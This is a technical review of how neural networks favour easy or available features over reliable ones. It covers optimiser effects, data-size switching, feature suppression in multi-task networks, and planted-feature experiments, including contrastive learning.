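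The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and was trained on 3,200 examples with a squared-error loss. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network relied more on the more available one. In one case where the shortcut was less predictive but more available, the bias was 0.53.

To test the effect of depth, Hermann and colleagues fixed the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85 and its amplification at 64 times that of the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut on the same data. To test the effect of unit type, the researchers compared linear, ReLU and tanh units with the same starting weights and data. Both nonlinear types produced more bias than the linear one, and a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Networks also preferred a shallowly embedded feature to one that lay behind several random layers.

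In photographs of birds, where the bird was 99% predictive of the label, networks also relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background made the networks more accurate on photographs in which the bird and background indicated different labels. These changes did not alter the background's predictivity, which is good evidence that availability caused the excess reliance.

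### What the kernel theorem explains

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theory for very wide networks with one hidden layer in the lazy regime. In this regime, a fixed function of pairs of inputs, called the neural tangent kernel, determines what the network learns. The theory assumes very little scatter within each class and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

It then asks how sensitive the learned function is to a small change in the amplification of each feature. For a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. For a ReLU network they are equal for the first eight derivatives, and at the ninth they differ by

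5670·(a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸·(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)/(a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹

where a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications. The sign depends only on which feature has the larger product of amplification and mean. If both are equally predictive, the function is more sensitive to the more available one. A less predictive feature can also win if its amplification makes up for its smaller mean.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, since a difference that first appears in the ninth derivative has almost no effect for small changes. It covers only one hidden layer, so it cannot explain why more layers add more bias. The compounding growth described above is a plausible reason, but the theorem doesn't include it because weights barely move in the lazy regime.

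Linear networks are "unbiased" only in a narrow sense. With very small scatter, a linear network can learn only multiples of one function, a₁μ₁x₁ + a₂μ₂x₂. In the theory, changing an amplification only rescales this function, and the measure of sensitivity does not depend on scale, so the sensitivity is zero for both features. But the function gives the larger feature more weight. For 4y and y, the weights are in the ratio 4:1, as in the one-layer example.

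In the experiments, linear networks were nearly unbiased because the features were noisy and not redundant, so the weights could offset any differences in feature size. A ReLU network could also offset these differences, so its bias comes from how it learns rather than from a limit on what it can express.

This does not conflict with the lasting preferences found in linear models. The preference for 4y over y requires redundant features. Lim and colleagues' small cluster gets less weight because its useful direction appears in only part of the data, while the scatter affects all of it.

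### Optimisers that remove the ordering

Gradient descent learns strong directions first because it moves each weight in proportion to its slope. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole, G = USVᵀ, and approximately replaces it with UVᵀ. This sets all the nonzero strengths in S to 1, so weak directions get steps as large as strong ones. DeepSeek has used Muon to train its V4 language model.

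Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version of Muon on two-layer linear networks. All directions grow at the same speed, and the time to learn a direction of strength s is proportional to √s. A direction of strength 1 is therefore learned in half the time of one of strength 4, whereas gradient descent learns the stronger direction first. In the two-layer version of the 4:1 example, treating each factor as a one-by-one matrix would make both weights grow equally to 1/5. The small feature would then supply 20% of the output instead of 0.4%.

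Muon seems to prevent suppression, and earlier studies found that it learns rare features much faster than gradient descent. Dragutinović and colleagues looked for drawbacks by adding one bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, at a position that gave away the answer. A network trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier than one trained with gradient descent. When the digit and pixel disagreed at the end of training, the Muon network followed the pixel more often and the gradient descent network followed the digit more often.

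On pictures without the pixel, gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was bright. Gradient descent concentrates on the strongest feature, which improves accuracy on these pictures if that feature is the digit but reduces it if it is the pixel.

Networks trained with Muon can also fail to learn structure that several problems share. In one test, a network performed the same underlying task across seven input formats and seven output formats, all using the same middle layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with gradient descent also solved the other 35. Simplified Muon fitted the training combinations just as well, but the resulting network failed on many of the others, and its middle layer used far more directions than the four the task required.

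A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, showed a similar difference. It learned to count in a cycle of eight numbers, in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with gradient descent, it handled the unseen step −2 nearly as well as step 2, but when trained with Muon, it did poorly on −2.

These experiments show that predictions about which feature a network learns first depend on the optimiser, and that predictions from deep linear networks may fail for models trained with Muon. They don't show that Muon is worse in practice, because the tasks were small, the experimenters deliberately withheld some combinations, and nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with plain gradient descent.

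### More data and more complex features

Marty and colleagues leave the path of training aside and predict a network's preferred feature from the number of training examples, N. They treat learning as compression. A learner describes the labels by first describing a model p and then correcting the model's errors, at a total cost, leaving out noise that no model could predict, of

L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label caused by its imperfect predictions. A model that uses a simple feature has a small L, and one that uses a more predictive but more complex feature has a small D. The complex one becomes cheaper once N exceeds

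(L_complex − L_simple)/(D_simple − D_complex)

If the complex model takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per label, the switch to the complex model comes at 10,000 examples. If both features predict the label perfectly, the complex model saves nothing per label, and no amount of data makes the complex feature worth learning. This agrees with the permanent preference between redundant features in linear models.

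To test the prediction, Marty and colleagues had networks classify pictures of handwritten digits as below or above 5. The digit's colour was a simple but less reliable clue. Every picture also had a watermark in its last column of pixels. The watermark was highly predictive, but the network had to memorise a bank of patterns to use it.

They first estimated how hard each feature was to learn by shuffling all the others and adding up a network's excess errors as it learned from more and more examples. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes with the features intact, and shuffled one feature at a time in the test pictures to see which one each network depended on. With more data, networks switched from colour to digit in one set-up and from digit to watermark in the other. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.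 Making the colour less reliable reduced the amount of data needed for the first switch, and adding patterns to the watermark bank increased the amount needed for the second.

Because of the second switch, training on more data can make a network stop using the feature people want it to use. If later pictures have different watermarks from the training pictures, a network trained on fewer examples may do better on them.

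The agreement is impressive, but Marty and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by how many examples a network needed to learn it. The experiment therefore shows that learning curves for separate features predict which one a network favors when they compete. It doesn't show that complexity measured independently of the network would predict this. The theory also considers only models that use a single feature, so it predicts an abrupt switch, whereas real networks shifted gradually and used both features near the switching point.

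The formula also implies that a feature that helps on fewer examples needs more data before it is worth using. If a feature improves predictions for only one example in a hundred, its average benefit per label is a hundredth of what it would be if it helped on every example, so the network needs a hundred times as much data.

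## Several tasks through one shared layer: when a feature is dropped

When each feature has its own label, learning one does not remove the error that drives learning of the other. A multi-task network can still fail to learn one of them, because the tasks share hidden units, the penalty on large weights and training time. A small linear example is enough to show the effect of each.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 900 carry a label for a majority task and 100 carry a label for a minority task. The majority label equals a feature x₁ and the minority label equals a feature x₂. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, so neither is more available than the other. The trunk computes one or more weighted sums of the features, and each head multiplies the trunk's outputs by weights of its own. If training averages the squared error over all 1,000 examples, it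 minimises

L = ½[0.9·E(x₁ − ŷ₁)² + 0.1·E(x₂ − ŷ₂)²]

where E is the average over inputs and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the answers of the two heads. The numbers 0.9 and 0.1 are the loss weights. For now, assume that there are enough examples for the averages to be exact.

### Too few units

Let the trunk have a single unit with the output x₁cos θ + x₂sin θ, where the angle θ sets the mix of the two features. The best majority head leaves an error of sin²θ and the best minority head leaves cos²θ, so the loss is

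½(0.9 sin²θ + 0.1 cos²θ)

The total loss is smallest at θ = 0, where the unit carries only x₁. The majority task then has no error, and the minority head can do no better than output zero for every input. An intermediate angle would be worse, because turning the unit towards x₂ raises the majority task's weighted loss nine times as much as it lowers the minority task's. Loss weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would lead to the same outcome. This is suppression in the causal sense, since the same unit would learn x₂ perfectly if the majority task were absent.

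The minority task does better if its label overlaps with the majority's. Suppose the minority label is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which gives the two target directions a cosine of 0.6. The best unit now turns about 3° away from x₁ and explains 99.7% of the variance in the majority label and 41% in the minority label. Most of that 41% comes from the overlap, since x₁ alone would explain 36%. The minority head therefore looks partly successful even though the trunk carries almost nothing of x₂, the feature that only the minority task needs.

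With two units, the trunk can carry both features and neither task has any error, whatever the loss weights.

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, proved general versions of both results for linear networks. If the trunk has at least as many units as there are tasks, there is a best solution in which every task gets exactly what it would have learned alone. If it has fewer, say r units, and the tasks have the same inputs, the trunk keeps the r strongest directions of the matrix

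Σ αᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

where yᵢ lists the labels of task i, expressed in the coordinates of the inputs, and αᵢ is its loss weight. In the example above, the two directions have strengths 0.9 and 0.1. The labels enter twice and the loss weight once, so making a task's labels three times as large protects its feature as much as multiplying its loss weight by nine. With k equally weighted tasks at right angles to each other, the total error is k − r. Ten such tasks sharing seven units lose three tasks' worth of accuracy between them.

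Wu, Zhang and Ré also showed that every local minimum of this loss is a global one. A linear network that converges to a minimum without the minority feature has therefore found the best solution its width allows. The result does not extend to ReLU networks, where a single task may also need several units.

An experiment on small networks shows the effect of width directly. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, trained networks with one shared hidden layer and two heads, from 100 random starts at each width. They used four tasks, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂, and always paired an A with a B. When they paired A₁ with B₂, the average accuracies were:

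| Hidden units | A₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 52% |
| 2 | 100% | 74% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

These accuracies are on the training data, so a shortage of examples does not explain the poor results for B₂. B₂ also seems to be the harder task. A₁ and B₁ need only two units to reach 100% together, whereas A₂ and B₂ need about five. In both mixed pairings, the single unit learned the easier task.

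When the two easier tasks shared one unit, their accuracies averaged 72% and 78%, with standard deviations of 25 percentage points, about the maximum possible for values between 50% and 100%. So in nearly every run, one task must have succeeded while the other stayed at chance, and which one succeeded depended on the random initialization. The linear example behaves the same way when the loss weights are equal, because every angle θ then gives the same loss.

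Wu, Zhao and colleagues propose a single number, S, for detecting such conflicts. They score each answer +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, average the product of the two scores for each pairing, and combine the averages as

S = E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂

If each task gave the same answers whichever task it was paired with, S would lie between −2 and 2. S averaged 2.31 at three units, so the answers did depend on the pairing. But S was close to zero at one unit, where suppression was most severe, so a value below 2 is not evidence that both features survived. The researchers advise against interpreting S when accuracy is near chance, and the plain accuracies are a better guide to whether a feature survived.

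### Weight decay

Adding units does not help if weight decay removes the minority feature. Give each feature its own hidden unit, and let w be the product of the unit's input weight and its head weight, so that w = 1 means the network has learned the feature fully. The cheapest way to get a product of w is to use two weights of size √w. With a decay of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, this costs λw. A task with loss weight p therefore minimises

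½p(1 − w)² + λw

which gives

w = max(0, 1 − λ/p)

With a decay of λ = 0.05, the majority feature has a strength of 0.94 and the minority feature has a strength of 0.5. The minority feature disappears once λ reaches 0.1. At λ = 0.15, the majority feature still has a strength of 0.83. The penalty is the same whether w is spread over several units or placed on one, so the width of the network doesn't change these results.

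The second layer is why weight decay removes the feature instead of only weakening it. In a one-layer model, the penalty is on w² and the strengths are p/(p + λ), or 0.86 and 0.40 for the same decay. The squared penalty on a small weight is very small, so the weight never has to reach zero.

In this case, the strength of the majority feature has no effect on the minority feature. A network trained only on the minority task, with its loss weight still at 0.1, would also end at zero. The ordinary single-task baseline, which has a loss weight of 1, would reach 0.85. Joint training therefore causes the failure through dilution, as with the small cluster in Lim and colleagues' noisy data.

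### Stopping early

Now remove the decay and keep two units. If the two weights on each feature's path start equal, the product grows at the rate

w′ = 2p·w(1 − w)

The early growth rates are 1.8 for the majority feature and 0.2 for the minority feature, so the minority feature takes nine times as long to reach any given strength. If both start at 0.001, the majority feature reaches 99% at t = 6.4, when the minority feature is at 0.4%. The minority feature reaches 99% at t = 57.5. A one-layer model also takes nine times as long to learn the minority feature, but it has learned 40% of it by the time it has learned 99% of the majority feature.

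This is only a delay, but the loss curve looks as if training has finished. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.050 by t = 6.4 and is still 0.045 at t = 20, because the minority feature has not yet started to grow quickly. A rule that stops training when the average loss levels off would end training during this plateau. Plotting each head's loss separately would show that one of them had hardly changed.

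The ninefold gap also depends on the optimiser, since the simplified version of Muon described earlier would learn both features at the same time.

### Averaging each head's loss over its own examples

The loss weights in this example come from how the training code averages errors. It divides both tasks' errors by 1,000, although only 100 examples have a minority label. If it instead divided the majority errors by 900 and the minority errors by 100, then averaged the two results, each task would have a weight of 0.5.

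| | Majority, weight 0.9 | Minority, weight 0.1 | Each task, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit: variance explained in the label | 100% | 0% | 100% in total, split in any way |
| Two units, decay of 0.15: final strength | 0.83 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Two units, no decay: time to reach 99% | 6.4 | 57.5 | 11.5 |

Weighting the tasks equally removes the imbalance caused by weight decay and early stopping. If the shared layer has only one unit, equal weights remove the preference for the majority task but not the shortage of units. The tasks still lose one task's worth of accuracy between them, and how that drop is divided depends on chance. Averaging by head is therefore a complete remedy only if the trunk is wide enough.

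The remedy also amplifies labelling mistakes in the minority task, because each minority label now counts nine times as much as a majority label. It requires a separate head for the minority task, so it can't be used when groups of raters with different preferences all supply labels for the same score.

Some weighting schemes do the opposite. Wu, Zhang and Ré designed one for tasks with noisy labels. It weights each task by how much of it lies in the strongest directions spanned by all the tasks together. On chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases, it raised the average score by 0.4 percentage points over equal weights. But this method can treat a task that needs its own feature as noise. If two tasks use x₁, a third uses x₂ and the method keeps only one direction, the third task gets a weight of zero.

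### Capacity measured in bits

The number of units is a rough measure of what a trunk can carry. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, measures capacity in bits instead. Let Z be the trunk's output and let I(Z; Yₜ) be the information it gives about the label of task t. If Z can hold at most C bits of information about the input, then

Σ I(Z; Yₜ) ≤ C + TC(Y₁, …, Y_T)

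The total correlation (TC) of the labels is the sum of their individual uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. It measures how redundant the labels are and is zero when they are independent.

To prove this, we rewrite the sum on the left as the information that Z gives about all the labels jointly, plus TC, minus the redundancy that remains among the labels once Z is known. This redundancy is never negative, and Z cannot hold more information about the labels than about the input, because the network computes Z from the input.

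If a trunk can carry only one bit and two tasks have independent, evenly balanced yes-or-no labels, the heads can get at most one bit of information about their labels in total. If the labels instead agree in nine out of ten cases, the maximum rises to 1.53 bits. A trunk that carries only the majority task's label reaches this maximum, since it gives one bit about that label and 0.53 bits about the other. The overlap helps the minority task in the same way as the cosine of 0.6 did in the linear example.

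When T tasks share a trunk, the bound implies that at least one task gets no more than (C + TC)/T bits, and that giving every task b bits requires a capacity of at least Tb − TC. If developers keep adding independent tasks to a trunk of fixed capacity, some task must eventually lose information. The bound does not identify which one, because it does not include loss weights. With two independent labels and one bit, it allows either the majority or the minority task to get the whole bit, or the two to split it evenly. Wu, Zhang and Ré showed that in linear networks, the loss weights and the size of the labels determine which task loses information.

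A limit in bits is also different from a limit in units. Suppose both labels are +1 or −1 and a single unit outputs 2y₁ + y₂. Its four possible values, −3, −1, 1 and 3, are enough to identify both labels. But y₂ alternates between −1 and +1 as the output increases, so a head that applies a single threshold cannot recover it, even though the trunk carries it. Khan's bound concerns the best possible head, so a simple head may fail long before the trunk reaches its limit in bits.

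Khan also compares a single shared trunk with several smaller ones, each serving a cluster of related tasks, at the same total capacity. According to a theorem in the paper, the tasks gain information from clustering if

Δ_shared − ΣΔₖ > TC_between

The left side is the drop in the redundancy that remains among the labels once the trunk's output is known. The right side is the redundancy between clusters, which the trunks can no longer use once they are separate. The proof assumes that every trunk fills its whole budget with information about the labels.

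This theorem does not readily explain why clustering helps, because a single trunk could hold the outputs of all the smaller trunks side by side within the same total budget. Each head would have at least as much information as with clustering. Clustering therefore cannot give the tasks more information in total than the best shared trunk. If clustering performs better in practice, the likely reason is that training did not find that trunk or that the heads could not extract the information from it.

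### The clustered-adapter experiment

Khan's experiments suggest the same conclusion. Khan froze the original weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained only adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that modify the model's layers. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions it can change, so rank serves as a proxy for capacity. The tasks were to detect the twelve most frequent labels in GoEmotions, a collection of short online comments labelled by emotion.

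Khan compared one adapter for all twelve labels with separate adapters for clusters of labels, keeping the total rank the same. The score is the chance that the model ranks a comment with the emotion above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Total rank | One shared adapter | Clustered adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.805 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 24 | 0.596 | 0.809 |
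| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

Sharing harmed some labels more than others. At rank 12, clustering raised the score for amusement from 0.564 to 0.809 and for curiosity from 0.675 to 0.886. Gratitude, which a word like "thanks" often signals, scored 0.98 with or without clustering. Optimism fell from 0.653 to 0.585, although that estimate is very uncertain. Feature suppression would look like this, with an easy label keeping its high score while others fall close to chance, but Khan did not test which features the adapters had learned.

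The case for limited capacity as the cause is weak. If the shared adapter had been too small, its score should have risen with rank, but it was 0.744 at rank 4 and lower at every higher rank. Splitting the labels up also seems to matter much more than which labels stay together. At rank 8, random clusters scored 0.800 and clusters of related labels scored 0.821. In another set of runs at rank 12, the scores were 0.824 and 0.827.

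The strongest evidence is in the appendix, where a single shared adapter of rank 4 scored 0.725 with ordinary training and 0.903 with PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that points against another task's. GradNorm, which adjusts the loss weights so that tasks learn at similar rates, reached 0.894. Separate networks for each label reached 0.929 but used more computation. A rank-4 adapter could evidently predict all twelve labels quite well, but ordinary training did not reach that solution.

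On eight language tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark, a shared adapter of rank 8 scored 0.712, slightly below the 0.723 for clustered adapters. Khan attributes the small gap to the GLUE tasks being less redundant, which leaves clusters with less to share. But by the capacity bound, the gap should be largest for tasks with little redundancy, and it was smallest on GLUE.

Khan clustered the tasks by the cosine between their gradients. The paper proves that in a linear model with Gaussian inputs, this cosine has the same sign as the correlation between the tasks' labels if the inputs are rescaled to vary equally in every direction.

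### When tasks need the same feature

So far, each feature has been one that only one task needs. When tasks need the same features, sharing a layer can help. Wu, Zhang and Ré trained one text network on six classification tasks and compared it with six separate networks, after choosing the best size for each network. The shared network had 100 units and averaged 85.1% accuracy, while the separate networks had 1,205 units in total and averaged 82.6%.

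Accuracy rose on four of the tasks and fell on two. It rose from 76.4% to 96.0% on film reviews, although part of that gain may come from another of the six datasets, which contains many of the same sentences. It fell from 85.7% to 78.7% on sorting questions by type, which has little to do with sentiment. The researchers had chosen the size of the shared layer for its average accuracy, and a size that is best on average can be too small for the task that has least in common with the others.

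They attribute the gains to a narrow trunk forcing tasks to pool their data. With one unit per task, each task can keep its own solution, including any noise it learned from a small dataset. But pooling can fail even when the targets are similar. In a simulation with one unit and two tasks whose targets had a cosine of 0.96, a source task with few examples made the other task worse if the two tasks' inputs varied mainly in different directions.

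Weight decay also encourages tasks to share features, even in a wide network. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out the cost for a linear network in which each feature has its own hidden unit. If two tasks use a feature with strengths β₁ and β₂, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

2√(β₁² + β₂²)

Summed over all features, this gives a penalty called the group lasso. The penalty is 4 when two tasks each use a different feature at strength 1, and 2.83 when they both use the same feature at that strength. Reusing a feature adds especially little to the penalty when the second task uses it weakly. If the majority task already uses a feature at strength 1, the minority task's use of it at strength 0.1 adds only 0.01, whereas a new feature at strength 0.1 would add 0.2.

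This changes the outcome of the decay example. With λ = 0.15 and loss weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the minority task learned nothing when it needed x₂. If it needs x₁ instead, its strength is 0.38, because the majority task already maintains most of the shared layer's weight on x₁ against decay.

The smaller weight penalty for reusing a feature can also suppress another feature when data are scarce. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both fit the few minority labels perfectly. Using x₂ would add 2 to the penalty, while reusing x₁ would add 0.83, so the solution with the smallest weights relies entirely on x₁, and the network never learns x₂ even though it has the capacity to. The two features compete as they would for a single label, but here the majority task lowers the penalty for using one of them.

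Lippl and Lindsey derived the penalty for networks with the smallest weights that fit the data, which is only an approximation to what gradient descent finds. Their simulations broadly support the penalty. When two tasks had forty features each and shared twenty or thirty, joint training needed fewer examples than training on one task, and the networks still learned the features the tasks did not share. When the features were similar but not identical, with a cosine of 0.9, joint training helped only if there were few examples. On photographs, with two categories as the main task and 98 others as the second, joint training improved a convolutional network but not a vision transformer.

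Shared features can also be faster to learn. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed linear networks with switches that turn parts of the network on or off for each example. Their network had M types of input and M types of output, and each of the M² input-output combinations was a task with the same underlying mapping. If P tasks share a pathway through the hidden layers, the pathway's middle weights grow at a rate proportional to P/M² and its outer weights at a rate proportional to √P/M².

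With ten types of input and output, a pathway for a single task has a rate of 0.01 in every layer, while a pathway shared by all 100 tasks has rates of 1 in the middle layers and 0.1 in the others. The shared pathway removes the error before the single-task pathways have grown. This is gradient starvation, but it is useful here because the shared solution also works for combinations absent from training. The shared solution emerged reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations, both in the simulations and in versions built from handwritten digits and small photographs. It also required small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights solved the training tasks but not the new combinations.

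Training favours the feature that the most tasks use, even when one task needs a different one. If nine of ten equally weighted tasks need x₁ and one needs x₂, a two-layer linear network starts to learn x₁ three times as fast as x₂. The gap is smaller than the ninefold one in the earlier example because the nine tasks share an input weight, but each must learn its own head weight.

### Many tasks with balanced or unbalanced needs

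More tasks can also reveal features that one task would miss. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied inputs with d dimensions in which only r directions matter for any task. In one version, each task uses a random subset of the r directions, and the label depends on whether an even number of them have a negative sign. Each direction is missing from half of these tasks, on average. With three directions, only one task in eight uses them all, but the chance that some direction is missing from all of ten random tasks is about 0.3%.

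In the analysis, training updates each head first and then the trunk. The combined gradient moves the representations of two inputs together if the inputs tend to have the same label across tasks. Inputs that differ in a relevant direction have the same label in only half the tasks, so the trunk learns to tell them apart. Directions that are irrelevant to every task fade from the trunk's representation. The remaining error provably shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks. In simulations with 32 dimensions and three relevant directions, more tasks gave a better trunk even with the same total number of examples.

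The theorem requires that each task have the same number of examples and that the tasks together depend about equally on every relevant direction. Collins and colleagues point out that a direction no task uses cannot be recovered. Their proof tolerates only small departures from perfect balance, so it does not cover a feature that only one task in ten needs.

Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, analyse that case for linear tasks. In their example, T − 1 tasks depend on one direction and a single task depends on another. The two directions have strengths of 1 − 1/T and 1/T across the tasks, or 0.9 and 0.1 for ten tasks. They prove that, across all collections of tasks with the same weakest strength, that strength governs how accurately any method can estimate the whole shared space.

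With n examples per task and d input dimensions, their guarantee bounds the error in this example at the order of √(d/n), as long as there are no more tasks than examples per task. The rare task could reach about the same accuracy from its own n examples, so the other tasks' data do not help find its direction. If the tasks outnumber the examples per task, the bound weakens to the order of √(dT)/n, where T is the number of tasks, so each additional majority task makes it slightly worse. This calculation includes sampling noise, which the earlier ones did not, so the difficulty remains even with the right number of units and no decay.

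Sharing a layer helps a minority task learn features that many other tasks also need, especially when the minority task has few examples. But it tends to suppress a feature that only the minority task needs if the shared layer is narrow, weight decay is strong relative to the task's loss weight, or training stops early.

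## Experiments with planted easy and hard features

The calculations so far began with features of known size and reliability, but in ordinary data these are unknown. In photographs of fruit, for example, colour, texture and shape vary together, and nobody knows exactly how well each one predicts the label. If a network trained on these photographs ignores shape, it may be because shape is hard to extract or because colour predicts the label better. Researchers therefore build datasets with planted features, so that they can change how easy one feature is to extract, how well it predicts the label or how often it appears, without changing the others.

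### Two digits and one label

*On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* reports an early test of this kind. It used the side-by-side digits described earlier, with a label for the left digit only. The researchers made the left digit less reliable by replacing it with noise in some pictures, and made the right digit more useful by matching it to the left one more often. They then measured how well the right digit could be decoded from the trained network's output.

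The right digit became less decodable as the left digit became more reliable, although the right digit's relation to the label had not changed. Each digit went through its own network, and the two outputs were combined only at the end, so the digits could not have competed for hidden units. They competed only through the label, as gradient starvation predicts. Across all settings, accuracy on the right digit correlated at 0.92 with the information that the right half of the picture added about the label, given the left half.

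The paper also derives a limit on how much a network can learn from one label. If the network learns features one after another, the total information they add about the label cannot exceed its entropy, which is 3.3 bits for ten equally common digits. With 33 features, at least one can add no more than 0.1 bits, however many examples there are. A second, independent label would raise the limit by its own entropy.

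In a further experiment, the two digits were unrelated and one convolutional network processed the whole picture. After the network was trained to label the left digit, a classifier could identify the right digit from the network's upper layer with 67.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% when the weights were random. Accuracy was 90% to 91% for three networks trained without labels to reconstruct or generate pictures. Training on a single label can therefore destroy information that random weights would have preserved. The experiment does not show one useful feature displacing another, because the right digit did not help predict the label.

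### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen found the same kind of loss for a feature that did predict the label. They drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of every combination, and trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Each test set included values of the other features that were absent from the training pictures. For example, a network trained to classify colour was tested on objects with new shapes.

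When the three features varied independently and the label followed shape, training made shape easier to decode. When colour always matched shape, so that either was enough to give the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. Shape was less decodable than before training in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in the layer after it, and near the output of ResNet-50. When texture matched shape instead, texture was less decodable than shape, and in AlexNet's last convolutional layer it was less decodable than before training.

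These results are good evidence of suppression in the causal sense. In both cases the label perfectly predicted shape, and the main difference was whether colour also predicted the label. The competing case had more training pictures (4,900 against 3,430), so a shortage of examples does not explain the loss.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on pictures in which one feature completely determined the label and a second matched it only some of the time. Training usually made the second feature less decodable than in an untrained network, by roughly the same amount whether the feature was unrelated to the label or matched it in half the pictures. Training made the feature slightly more decodable only when it matched the label in nine out of ten pictures.

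### A reliable hard feature against an unreliable easy one

In those pictures, the feature the network suppressed was never more reliable than the one it favored. To test whether a network would favor an easier feature over a more reliable one, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which depended on whether two inputs differed. The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples, and they varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%.

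A small network trained on 256 examples relied on the hard feature when the easy one was unreliable. It switched before the two were equally reliable, and already relied more on the easy feature when that feature was right 80% of the time. Because the two features erred independently, the best rule was to follow the hard feature whenever they disagreed. This would have given an overall accuracy of 90%, compared with 80% for following the easy feature.

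The hard feature was also missing from the network's upper layer, so the output weights were not the only problem. A linear classifier could decode the feature reliably only in networks that used it, and a nonlinear classifier with 2,048 examples did hardly better. Classifiers could still decode a single input from the hard half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the information needed to compute the feature but had not learned to combine it.

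The switch at or below 80% probably depends on the size of the training set. By the formula from Marty and colleagues, a model that is right 90% of the time saves about 0.25 bits per label over one that is right 80% of the time. That comes to about 65 bits over 256 examples, so the hard feature is worth learning only if it adds fewer than 65 bits to the model's description. With ten times as many examples, the limit would be about 650 bits. Hermann and Lampinen's result therefore shows that an easier feature can beat a more reliable one, but the 80% figure may not hold for training sets of other sizes.

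### Contrastive learning, where the picture is its own label

A contrastive network has to match the two altered copies, or views, of each picture among all the views in a batch. For views i and j of the same picture, the usual loss is

−log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ)]

where s measures the similarity of two representations, the sum runs over every other view in the batch, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar candidates. Any property that the two views share and other pictures lack will lower this loss. In effect, the identity of the picture is a single label, and all the shared properties compete to predict it.

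Chen, Calvin Luo and Lala Li built three datasets to measure the competition. In the first, they added a random n-bit number to each picture, stored in extra channels alongside the red, green and blue ones and identical in both views. After contrastive training on handwritten digits, they fitted a linear classifier to recognise the digits from the network's representation. The classifier's accuracy fell quickly once the number had a few bits. Larger batches and other contrastive losses did not prevent this, and it also happened with two photograph datasets. An autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the picture, was hardly affected.

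So few bits are enough because the chance that another picture has the same n-bit number is only 2⁻ⁿ. In a batch of 1,024 pictures, a five-bit number leaves about 32 others that match, a ten-bit number leaves one, and a fifteen-bit number usually leaves none. With no other matches, the number alone identifies the right partner, and almost no error remains for learning anything else. For each extra bit, the batch would have to double in size to keep the same number of false matches. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the necessary batch size grows exponentially with the number of bits.

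Their second dataset consisted of photographs overlaid with copies of a handwritten digit. The number of distinct digit images ranged from zero to 60,000. As this number rose, the contrastive network's representation became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the photographed objects. A network trained with object labels kept almost the same accuracy throughout.

The third dataset varied availability through size. Two digits shared a canvas 112 pixels wide. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. These are the accuracies (%) for the digit whose size did not change:

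| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | Contrastive, τ = 0.05 | Contrastive, τ = 0.2 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

At the higher temperature, a large neighbouring digit reduced accuracy on the small digit almost to the level of an untrained network. The lower temperature delayed this drop but did not prevent it. The difference in size caused the harm, not crowding, because in a related experiment contrastive networks learned as well from pictures with eight digits of equal size as from pictures with one.

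Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures are not fully realistic. The random number is also an extreme example of a competing feature, because it helps with matching but is useless for every later task. In practice, developers try to remove such clues by changing them between the two views, for example by randomly shifting the colours, but this works only if they know which clue to remove.

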